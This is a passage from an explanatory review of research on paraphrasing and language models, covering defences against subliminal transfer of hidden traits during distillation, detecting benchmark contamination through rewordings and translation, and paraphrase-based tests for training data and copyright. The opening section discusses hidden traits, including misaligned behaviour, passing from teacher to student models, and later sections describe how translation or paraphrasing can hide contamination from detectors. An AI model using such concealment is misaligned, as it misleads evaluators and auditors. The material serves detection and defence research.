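where L_data is its error on the training examples and D measures how far its predicted probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ(t) is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The student can therefore adapt more freely once the early part of training, when the penalty works best, is over.

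In the experiments with math reasoning, ordinary training raised the probability that a student would name the teacher's favorite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Training with the penalty raised it by 0.9 points. The students learned nearly as much math, with average gains of 22.2 points instead of 23.0, although one model gained 7.3 points less. The penalty gave more consistent results than rewording the prompts.

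Other methods target the trait more directly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the student moves along a direction associated with the trait, which requires knowing the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding hidden traits without that knowledge and preventing their transfer. It reports that this works without reducing performance on the intended task, and demonstrates subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training data.

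It is unclear how well the early penalty would work against dangerous traits. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misaligned behavior in the models they used, so they tested the penalty only on animal preferences and a habit of answering in French.

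## Rewording test questions to expose benchmark contamination

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are public, and other websites copy the questions and answers, so developers who gather training text from the web can accidentally include parts of a test. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

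*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model can memorize a test question without using the memory to answer it. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much memory could matter on medical exams. Twelve models scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on questions they couldn't, and the gap was 14.5 points when the test left out the answer choices. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because questions about well-known facts are easier to answer and those facts are also more common in training text.

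### Why searches for copied text miss rewordings

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers keep their training data private.

The search also misses reworded copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) gives the example of a math problem that begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." In the reworded copy, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The rest changes in the same way, so the two versions have the same numbers and answer but share no run of ten words.

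To find out how much such copies could raise a score, Yang and colleagues had a strong model reword whole benchmarks. If a standard search still matched a rewording to its original, the model reworded it again. They then trained Llama 2 13B on the rewordings and tested it on the original questions. For the coding benchmark, they used the related model CodeLlama 13B.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on rewordings |
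|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores were about as high as those of GPT-4, then the leading model. Accidental contamination would have a smaller effect, since the MMLU model was trained on the reworded test 16 times and a test question in a web crawl may appear only once or twice. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a test from copies that a search for shared wording would not find.

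Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step detector. A search program first finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test question. A strong model such as GPT-4 then checks whether one text in each pair is a rewording of the other. The detector needs the second step because no single similarity threshold works for every subject. A threshold strict enough for algebra misses reworded sociology questions, while a looser one flags many algebra questions that only share a topic. In tests on MMLU and HumanEval, a search for shared ten-word sequences caught none of the rewordings, and the new detector caught nearly all of them with few or no false alarms.

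The detector found matches in real training data. A sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, had matches for 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a data set written by an OpenAI model, had matches for 12.8%, so developers can contaminate a model without copying anything from the web. The official training set for MATH, a math benchmark, contained rewordings of 79 of the benchmark's 5,000 test questions. Not every match is a leak, though. One HumanEval problem asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which programmers often write without having seen the benchmark.

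A newer search suggests that the problem persists. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data, and all the data from its later training. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the programming site CodeForces. They counted as duplicates both reworded problems and any other training examples that teach the model how to solve the test problem. No standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

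### Comparing scores on original and reworded questions

Someone without access to the training data can compare the model's scores on the original questions and on paraphrases with the same correct answers. A lower score on the paraphrases may be a sign of memorization.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on reworded versions of about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. The first was an ordinary paraphrase, and the second also replaced the names of people and things with descriptions. For example, a question about Napoleon might ask about the emperor who died on Saint Helena.

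| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Described indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar take the falling averages as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording. The drops for Llama and Qwen are large enough to take seriously, but the study includes no model known to be free of MMLU questions, so it can't show how far an uncontaminated model's score would have fallen. The indirect versions are also harder, because the model first has to work out who or what the question is about.

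Some of the scores are doubtful too. A second table, broken down by subject, gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%. If the other four models' scores are right, the two GPT-4o models must have averaged about 69% on the originals, not 56%. GPT-4o's surprising improvement on paraphrases may therefore be an error. DeepSeek-R1's 29% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it stored the test vaguely, without its exact wording, but a fault in running the model or reading its answers seems at least as likely.

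They also point out that accuracy with indirect descriptions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and that web searches had found many questions from related subjects. The accuracy drops match the search results only loosely, because the same searches found the most copies in science and math subjects, yet math accuracy fell by only 5.1 points.

### A test with known contamination

Researchers can check the method better on models whose training they control. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained some copies of each model on the test questions and left another copy clean.

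Their method changes the image and the correct answer but not the wording of the question. For example, a question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the sign in the photo reads 35. An image generator produces a similar scene in which the sign reads 45. A model that looks at the picture can answer both versions, while a model that has memorized "35" gets the second one wrong. The researchers discarded altered images that no longer had a clear answer, which left 440 of the 765 questions in the RealWorldQA benchmark.

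To test contamination by paraphrase, the researchers also had GPT-4o reword the RealWorldQA questions so that the new versions shared few word sequences with the originals. They then trained copies of the model LLaVA 1.5 on the rewordings. In the table, "few parameters" means they trained only a small set of added parameters, and "most parameters" means they trained the whole language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder.

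| Copy of LLaVA | Times it saw the test | Original questions | Altered images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| Few parameters | 1 | 52.0% | 40.0% | −12.0 |
| Few parameters | 3 | 59.1% | 38.9% | −20.2 |
| Most parameters | 1 | 56.1% | 53.4% | −2.7 |
| Most parameters | 3 | 63.6% | 49.8% | −13.9 |

The clean copy of the model did slightly better on the altered images than on the originals, so the altered images were not harder. Every contaminated copy did worse. The method could detect contamination even when a model had trained on paraphrased test questions, because it changed the correct answer. A memorized answer is then wrong, whatever wording the model trained on, whereas rewording the question alone leaves that answer correct.

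Park and colleagues treat any drop in score as a sign of contamination, so that the test does not need a clean model. This rule is weak in the mildest cases. A drop of 2.7 points is 12 questions out of 440, which could be chance. Comparing the result with the clean copy's makes it more convincing, because the two copies' changes in score differ by seven points.

### Other reasons for a drop

Models can fail a reworded question for reasons unrelated to memory. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, along with about 20 rewordings per problem. A separate model had checked that each rewording still had the same answer. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording. The second measure is severe, because a single failure among many rewordings counts against the model.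 With one rewording per problem, a model's result changed from right to wrong or the reverse on about a fifth of the problems.

In all 12 cases where a model had solved more than 60% of a benchmark's original problems, rewording made it fail more problems it had solved than it solved problems it had failed. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 95% of the time has far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. A tester who knew only that a strong model's score had fallen could easily mistake this effect for contamination.

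Thakur and colleagues attribute the changes to wording, but some may have other causes. GSM8K and MMLU are old public benchmarks, so the models may have memorized some of the original problems. Some rewordings may also be faulty, since a model approved them and no human checked its judgments. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers under the most damaging type of rewording, which breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the researchers' printed example, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, and the part of the rewording they show leaves out the measurements needed for the answer.

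A paraphraser can also change a question's meaning. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a rewording that turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States. The benchmark's original answer was then wrong, so a model that answered the new question correctly would have lost a point.

Conversely, a model whose score doesn't fall may still be contaminated, because what it learned from a leaked question may help it just as much when the wording changes. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had a code name and four possible values, and only private training data revealed which value went with the code name. Singh trained one copy of a model on the private data for half the tasks and another copy on the data for the rest, so for each task, one copy had been trained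 on the answer and the other had not. The table shows how many percentage points the private data added to accuracy.

| Model and programming language | Original task | Paraphrased task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 |

A comparison of original and paraphrased scores would have missed almost all of this contamination. The design makes contamination unusually likely to survive paraphrasing, because rewording a question does not change which value belongs to a code name. But a fact that answers an ordinary test question can also survive rewording. If the model learned from several reworded copies, the official wording may not be especially familiar to it.

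Training on leaked questions can also raise a model's scores on questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves of the benchmark. It did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but its accuracy there was close to chance, so the comparison is weak. A model that has learned the patterns of one benchmark will probably do well on rewordings of its questions too.

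### A comparison with a clean model

A clean reference model helps to separate memory from the other causes. Suppose a suspect model scores 80% on the original questions and 72% on the rewordings, while a model that has never seen the benchmark scores 70% and 67%. The excess drop is

(80 − 72) − (70 − 67) = 5 percentage points

The reference model's three-point drop is an estimate of how much the rewording itself hurts. The other five points could be due to memorization.

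Whether five points is more than chance depends on the number of questions and on how many individual answers changed. Let a be the share of questions a model got right only in the original wording, and b the share it got right only after rewording. Its drop is a − b. With n questions, the standard error of the drop is

√[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Rewording them changes the suspect model's answers from right to wrong on 12% and from wrong to right on 4%, a net drop of 8 points. For the reference model, the figures are 9% and 6%, a net drop of 3 points. The standard errors of these drops are 1.24 and 1.22 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the 5-point excess drop is √(1.24² + 1.22²), or about 1.7 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

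Treating the four scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval that includes zero. The tester therefore needs to keep the result for every question, not just the totals. With only 96 questions, as in Reddy and Karmakar's study, the suspect model's drop alone would have a standard error of four points.

Apart from chance, the suspect model's five-point excess could come mostly from its higher starting score, which gave it more correct answers to lose. The reference model lost 9 of its 70 points and recovered 6 of the 30 it had missed. At the same rates, the suspect model would lose 10.3 points and gain 4, for a drop of 6.3. That would leave only 1.7 points of its 8-point drop unexplained, which is about one standard error. A reference model with a similar score would avoid this problem, but testers may struggle to find one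 that is certainly uncontaminated.

Another option is to write new questions of the same kind. Braun describes GSM1k, a set of math problems that its creators matched to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. A contaminated model should do worse on these even if it can answer reworded versions of the old questions. *ConStat* (2024) combines several such comparisons into a statistical test. The test distinguishes models that lose their advantage when the wording changes from models that lose it only on new questions or a different benchmark. The paper reports very high contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi 34B.

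### Rewording as a repair

Rewording might also repair a leaked benchmark, which would be much cheaper than writing a new one. Sun and colleagues note that the 448 expert questions in the science benchmark GPQA cost more than $120,000. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) rewrites a test by changing sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and translating questions into another language and back. It reports that this restores accurate scores for contaminated models, but it also acknowledges that the models it used as clean examples had probably seen some of the test data.

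*Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) rewrites leaked questions during testing to keep the model from simply recalling the answers. According to the paper, a benchmark is no longer usable once a model has generalized from the leaked questions, because rewording cannot undo what the model has learned. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also intervenes during testing, without retraining the model or needing its training data.

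Earlier evaluations of such repairs often checked whether a contaminated model's score on the new version matched its score before contamination. Sun and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose a clean model answers only the first two of five questions correctly, and after contamination it answers only the last two of the reworded questions correctly. It scores 40% both times, but its results have changed on four of the five questions, so the new test may be measuring something different.

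They therefore compare results question by question, with two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and the reworded test.
- Resistance is the share of reworded questions on which a model gets the same result before and after someone trains it on the original test.

Fidelity here refers to a model's answers, whereas elsewhere it refers to the meaning of a text. A useful repair needs both fidelity and resistance to contamination. Leaving the test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no extra resistance, while replacing math problems with history questions would give high resistance but the test would no longer measure math.

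Sun and colleagues tested 20 repair methods on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They kept only models that passed three contamination detection methods, then contaminated them in two ways. Mild contamination meant training once on the test mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, and intensive contamination meant training three times on the test alone. The table shows average results for some of the methods on MMLU.

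| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Inference-time decontamination | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Rewording with added context, extra wrong answers and shuffled choices | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis of the same topic | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

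Clean-Eval changed a clean model's result on about 12% of the questions and barely improved resistance. Heavier edits improved resistance more but also changed more of the clean models' results. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test on every benchmark. The four methods that wrote new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but they had low fidelity. One replaced a question about the products of a chemical reaction with a request to compare that reaction to others.

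Low fidelity does not prove that a rewording is bad, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that even a perfect paraphrase would change some of a clean model's answers. The resistance score is also imperfect, because training on a test can change a model's answers for reasons other than memorization. The case against Clean-Eval still holds, though, because its resistance is almost the same as the original test's under identical training.

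Rewriting had a larger effect on RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and events. Under mild contamination, Clean-Eval raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.810, and translation into Chinese raised it to 0.966. Fidelity stayed above 0.96, but this may be due more to the benchmark than to the rewriting. If clean models could answer almost none of the questions, they would fail them in any wording, and fidelity would automatically be high.

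### Hiding contamination through translation

Translation makes copies even harder to find than rewording does. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on a Chinese translation of MMLU, the model's score on the English test rose to at least 80.9%. A search for shared words found none of the translated questions, and a similarity search built for English found very few.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested whether detectors that examine the model instead of its training data do any better. They trained four models on English data plus a growing share of the MMLU test in Arabic, then gave them the English test.

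| Model | Score with no Arabic test questions | Score with the whole test in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Some of the improvement may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have learned mainly how to respond to the format. The experiment had no comparison with Arabic questions from outside the test. On a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, the effect was inconsistent, and Mistral's score fell sharply after it trained on the whole test in Arabic.

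The two detectors mostly missed the contamination. One hides a wrong answer choice and has the model fill it in, which only a model that has seen the test should be able to do. Abbas and colleagues also shuffled the choices to test whether the models had memorized the original positions. Only Llama gave a clear signal at the higher levels of contamination. The other detector, Min-K%++, looks for text to which the model assigns unusually high probabilities. It did no better than chance on MMLU for any model, presumably because the models had never trained on the English wording.

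Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and measuring the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer in all three. For Qwen, this share rose from 9% without contamination to 80% when half the test had leaked. Mistral's score on the English test rose the most of the four models, but its agreement across languages changed only modestly. High agreement also does not prove contamination, because a model that knows the subject well will give the same answer in every language.

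## Comparing a text with its paraphrases to detect training data

A drop in accuracy on reworded questions can reveal contamination only if the text has answers to score. A novel or a news article has none, so a tester has to check whether the model recognizes the wording itself. A model trained on a passage should favor the original wording over equally good paraphrases.

The paraphrases act as a control. A model may assign a high probability to a passage because the subject is common or the sentences are simple, even if the passage was not in its training data. A good paraphrase has the same subject and is about as simple, so a preference for the original suggests that the model memorized it. This comparison is a type of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The tester can have the model pick the original out of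 a list, or can compare the probabilities it assigns to each version.

### A multiple-choice test for books

Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, used the multiple-choice form to look for copyrighted books:

1. A paraphraser, Claude 2, rewrites a passage of about 128 tokens in three ways.
2. The tested model sees the original and the three paraphrases and has to say which one is the book's exact text.
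3. It answers again for each of the 24 possible orders of the four options, because models tend to favor certain positions.
4. The tester averages the results over about 30 passages from the book.
5. The tester compares this average with the averages for books that came out after the model's training ended.

If the tester can see a model's probabilities for the letters A to D, they can correct for position more directly. On books that were not in the model's training data, each letter should be about equally probable. Duarte and colleagues measured how far the probabilities were from equal on 30 such books and adjusted the model's later answers to compensate.

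The researchers tested 165 books. For older books that they suspected were in the training data, ChatGPT picked the original passage over its paraphrases 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73% of the time. Given the first half of a passage, the same models closely reproduced the second half in at most 8% of cases. Recognizing a text is much easier than reciting it, so the quiz can detect training data that a recitation test misses.

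On five other models, the AUC for telling suspect books from new ones averaged 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers stress the improvement over Min-K% Prob, which uses a text's least probable tokens and averaged 0.84. A simpler method, which compares a passage's probability with that of the same passage in lowercase, averaged 0.90.

Ten people who took the quiz picked the original 34% of the time, and they did better on the new books than on the old ones. Duarte and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases of older books were not easier to spot. But a model may detect differences in style that people miss. Claude 2.1's AUC was 0.95 with paraphrases by Claude 2.0 and 0.88 with paraphrases by ChatGPT, which suggests that it could partly recognize paraphrases by a related model and rule them out.

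The method also needs a lot of text. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 600 single passages and got scores of only 58 to 63 out of 100. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a running time of 590 seconds per book on Llama 2 70B and points out errors in the original data set.

### A quiz for benchmark questions

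Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) applied the same idea to benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote four versions of each test item, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the sentence structure. The tested model could also choose a fifth option, "None of the provided options."

Golchin and Surdeanu handle position bias with two quizzes. In the first, all four texts are rewordings, so a preference for one position can only be bias. In the second, the original replaces a rewording in a position that the model chose less than a fifth of the time in the first. They repeat the second quiz for every such position and report the highest score.

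For example, they gave GPT-4 100 items from the news data set AG News. In the first quiz, it chose A 29 times, the fifth option 71 times, and B, C and D never. It chose the original 88 times when the originals were at B, 80 times when they were at C, and 75 times when they were at D. They therefore estimated that the model had seen 88% of the items.

Some of these choices could be luck, so Golchin and Surdeanu also give a lower estimate:

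κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of originals that the model found, and pₑ is how often it chose the same position when that position held a rewording. When originals from a set of movie reviews were in one position, GPT-3.5 found 55% of them, and it chose that position 16% of the time when it held a rewording. The lower estimate is (0.55 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 46%.

To check the quiz, they fine-tuned two models on 1,000 items from each of two recent data sets. They then gave each model 100 items and varied whether it had trained on all, half or none of them. The table shows the upper estimates.

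| Model and data set | Trained on all | Trained on half | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% |

The low figures in the last column are good evidence that these two models did not pick out originals by style alone. The middle column makes the results look more accurate than they are. On AuTexTification, GPT-3.5 missed 15 of the 50 items it had trained on and wrongly picked 13 it had not, so the two kinds of error nearly canceled out.

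On seven public benchmarks, GPT-4's estimated contamination ranged from 51% to 95%. There was no comparable check for GPT-4. It had also written the rewordings, so it may have recognized its own writing and chosen the one text that looked different. The first quiz cannot rule this out because it contains no human-written text.

### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose a model picks the original for 40 of 100 passages, with four options each. If it were guessing, it would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.33. The result is

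z = (40 − 25) / 4.33 = 3.46

standard deviations above chance. A guessing model would do this well less than once in 1,000 tries.

The calculation treats each passage as one piece of evidence. If the tester asks about each passage in all 24 orders, the model gives 2,400 answers, but the 24 answers about one passage are not independent. Treating them as independent would wrongly give z = 17 for 960 correct answers.

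The calculation also assumes that a model that has never seen the book gets a quarter of the answers right. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) show that the rate can be much higher. On books that came out after the models were trained, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. They explain that more capable models are better at telling human writing from machine paraphrases. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's 31% as the baseline, 40 correct answers give z = 1.9, much weaker evidence. GPT-4o would normally score far above 40 on a book it had never seen.

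### Paywalled books

Comparing old books with new ones is meant to solve this problem, since a model that only recognizes human writing should do so equally well for both. Rosenblat and colleagues used DE-COP this way to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled text from O'Reilly Media's technical books. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.56 and 0.54, close to chance.

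The GPT-4o result comes from 19 older books and only five newer ones. An AUC of 0.82 means the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Parts of two of the newer books were available as early releases before the training cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those releases, the study underestimated the true separation. Leaving out one of these two books raised the AUC for paywalled and free text combined from 0.79 to 0.86.

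Rosenblat and colleagues checked whether Claude's style or a gradual change in how people write could explain the result. Paraphrases by two unrelated models gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.81 on a sample where Claude's had given 0.74, so the result did not depend on Claude's style. The researchers also moved the dividing date to earlier points, where both groups contained books the model might have seen. For single paragraphs, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.58 with these false dates and 0.64 with the real one. A gradual change in writing would probably have produced a similar separation at other dates.

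They call the findings preliminary. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, also runs the company whose books they tested, which they disclose.

Their data also raises a question about the original DE-COP results. Duarte and colleagues calculated the AUC after choosing the score threshold that best separated the two groups of books. When Rosenblat and colleagues did the same, GPT-4o mini's AUC on paywalled text rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with no change to the model.

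### Comparing probabilities

In the probability form of the test, the model doesn't answer a question. The tester feeds it each version of the text and records the probability of every token. For a text x with T tokens, the average log probability is

ℓ(x) = (1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model's preference for the original is ℓ(original) minus the average of ℓ over the paraphrases. This takes one pass per text and gives a finer measure than a choice between four letters. But the tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a supplied text. Anyone can calculate these for a model with public weights, while many commercial services return only the text that the model writes.

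In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the principle by pre-training their own models. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, chose one of each pair at random, and inserted it into the training data up to 256 times. If a model then tends to assign higher probability to the inserted versions than to their paraphrases, neither style nor age can explain the difference, because the inserted versions were chosen at random.

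A tester who finds a text already on the internet has no such guarantee. In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) compare a model's confidence on benchmark questions with its confidence on rewordings of them, and report signs of contamination in almost all the models and benchmarks they tested. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) object that the two sets of questions differ in more than how familiar they are to the model, because people wrote one and a model wrote the other. A program that only counted words could tell originals from rewordings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five data sets.

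This difference can distort results in either direction. Rastogi and colleagues point out that language models tend to be biased toward machine-written text, which could hide a model's memory of the original. But in a multiple-choice quiz, a model that can spot the human-written option may seem to remember a passage it has never seen. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) argues that detecting machine-written text and detecting training data are nearly the same statistical problem, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

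### Publishing one paraphrase and keeping the rest

Rastogi and colleagues avoid the problem by never comparing a human text with a machine text. Their method, STAMP, requires the owner of a text to prepare before publishing it:

1. A model rewrites each document several times. Each version carries a watermark with a different secret key, so it slightly favors a different set of tokens.
2. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private.
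3. Later, the owner measures how improbable a suspect model finds the public version and the private ones.
4. A paired test checks whether the public versions are consistently less surprising to the model.

For document i, let dᵢ be the perplexity of the public version minus the average perplexity of the private versions. With n documents, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of the differences and s is their standard deviation. Suppose that d̄ is −0.2 and s is 3 for 1,000 documents. The preference for the public version is tiny compared with the variation between documents, but t is −2.1, and a model that had never seen them would produce a value this low less than 2% of the time.

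The same program wrote all the versions, and only the random key differs, so a model that was not trained on the published text should not favor it. The word-counting program that could spot the human originals did no better than chance at telling two watermarked versions apart.

To test STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia further on 6.7 billion tokens. These tokens included four reworded benchmarks, each less than 0.001% of the data, with every question appearing once. The table gives p-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detection.

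| Benchmark | PaCoST | STAMP without watermarks | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.00012 |
| ARC-C | 0.33 | 0.0051 | 0.00028 |
| MMLU | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.0014 | 0.0000066 |

STAMP detected all four benchmarks even without watermarks, so most of its advantage over PaCoST comes from comparing texts of the same kind. Adding watermarks reduced the p-values further, by a factor of about 18 to 210. In the same experiment, standard membership tests on single questions did no better than chance. STAMP works because it combines a very weak preference across hundreds of questions, and about 600 questions were enough for consistent detection.

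The test also gave no false positives. On a Pythia model that had not trained on the reworded texts, the p-values were between 0.21 and 0.55. Rastogi and colleagues also tested the contaminated model on other questions from the same benchmarks, reworded with the same public key. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73, so the model had not just learned to assign higher probability to the words the key favors.

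To use STAMP, owners have to accept a machine's rewording of their work. Researchers who reviewed rewritten abstracts of their own papers rated 28 of 40 acceptable or better, and said 11 needed minor edits and one needed major edits. Novelists might be less willing to accept a rewording. STAMP doesn't work for text that has already been published, and it requires the suspect model's token probabilities. Rastogi and colleagues tested it only on continued training, where the model sees the text fairly late, not on a model trained from scratch.

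### Old texts, new texts

Most tests for published texts still need examples that the model certainly has not seen, and the easiest source is text newer than the model. This makes it hard to tell whether a test is detecting training data or just older text. Braun describes work by Das and colleagues in which a program with no access to the tested model scored highly on several standard data sets for membership inference. The program could distinguish texts inside the training data from those outside it by topic and vocabulary, because the two groups came from different periods.

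A comparison is fairer when the texts inside and outside the training data come from the same collection. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) made such a comparison with Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and, as Braun summarizes it, found that the attacks did barely better than chance. The training data was very large, the models had seen most texts in it about once, and many texts outside it closely resembled texts inside it.

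DE-COP is less exposed to this problem because it compares each passage with its own paraphrases, which mention the same people and events. But if a paraphraser modernizes the prose of an old novel, the original may stand out for its style more than the original of a recent novel would. A model could then score higher on old books without having been trained on them. Duarte and colleagues also note that people often quote bestsellers online, so a model may recognize a passage without having been trained on the book itself.

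### Models trained on paraphrases

All these methods test whether a model has memorized particular wording, which a developer can prevent by paraphrasing the text before training. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased text may still contain sensitive information even though it no longer matches the original string.

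Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested this for the case where a developer wants to hide the source. Their program keeps headings, citations and code unchanged, writes three paraphrases of each prose section, and selects the one that best balances similar meaning with different words. A stricter version also removes names, numbers and dates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either the originals or the paraphrases, then ran nine membership tests with the original texts.

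The table shows AUCs for the strongest test, which compares the model's probabilities with those of another model.

| Texts | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on paraphrases without names, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Web pages | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
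| Medical papers (PubMed) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The age of the texts does not explain these results, because a test that used only their vocabulary scored between 0.50 and 0.53. Paraphrasing weakened the signal without removing it. The loss is more serious when false alarms must be rare, as they must be for someone accusing a developer. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the strongest test detected 12% to 20% of the texts when the model had trained on the originals and 3% to 8% when it had trained on paraphrases.

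These figures are for training only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers trained all of the model's parameters, the tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. Ertan and colleagues argue that even these results would be poor evidence in court, because rewording shifts the scores and a judge would have no stable threshold for deciding that a model had seen a text.

They also report that the model learned as much from the paraphrases as from the originals. Judge models gave its answers an average score of 52.8 after training on the paraphrases and 49.5 after training on the originals. But the model had already scored 47.8 before training, so the questions were not very sensitive to what it learned.

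A test can also miss training data when the tester has only a reworded copy of the text. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four models math problems that the models could complete word for word. A test based on perplexity flagged 70% to 96% of the problems in their original wording and 29% to 64% after rewording. The problems used as clean examples were newer, so this comparison shares the weakness of other tests that divide texts by date.

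Ertan and colleagues suggest that testers could query a model with many paraphrases of the suspect text and combine the results. A model trained on a paraphrase might react to wording close to that in its training data. They do not settle whether this would give stable evidence against a developer who is trying to avoid detection.

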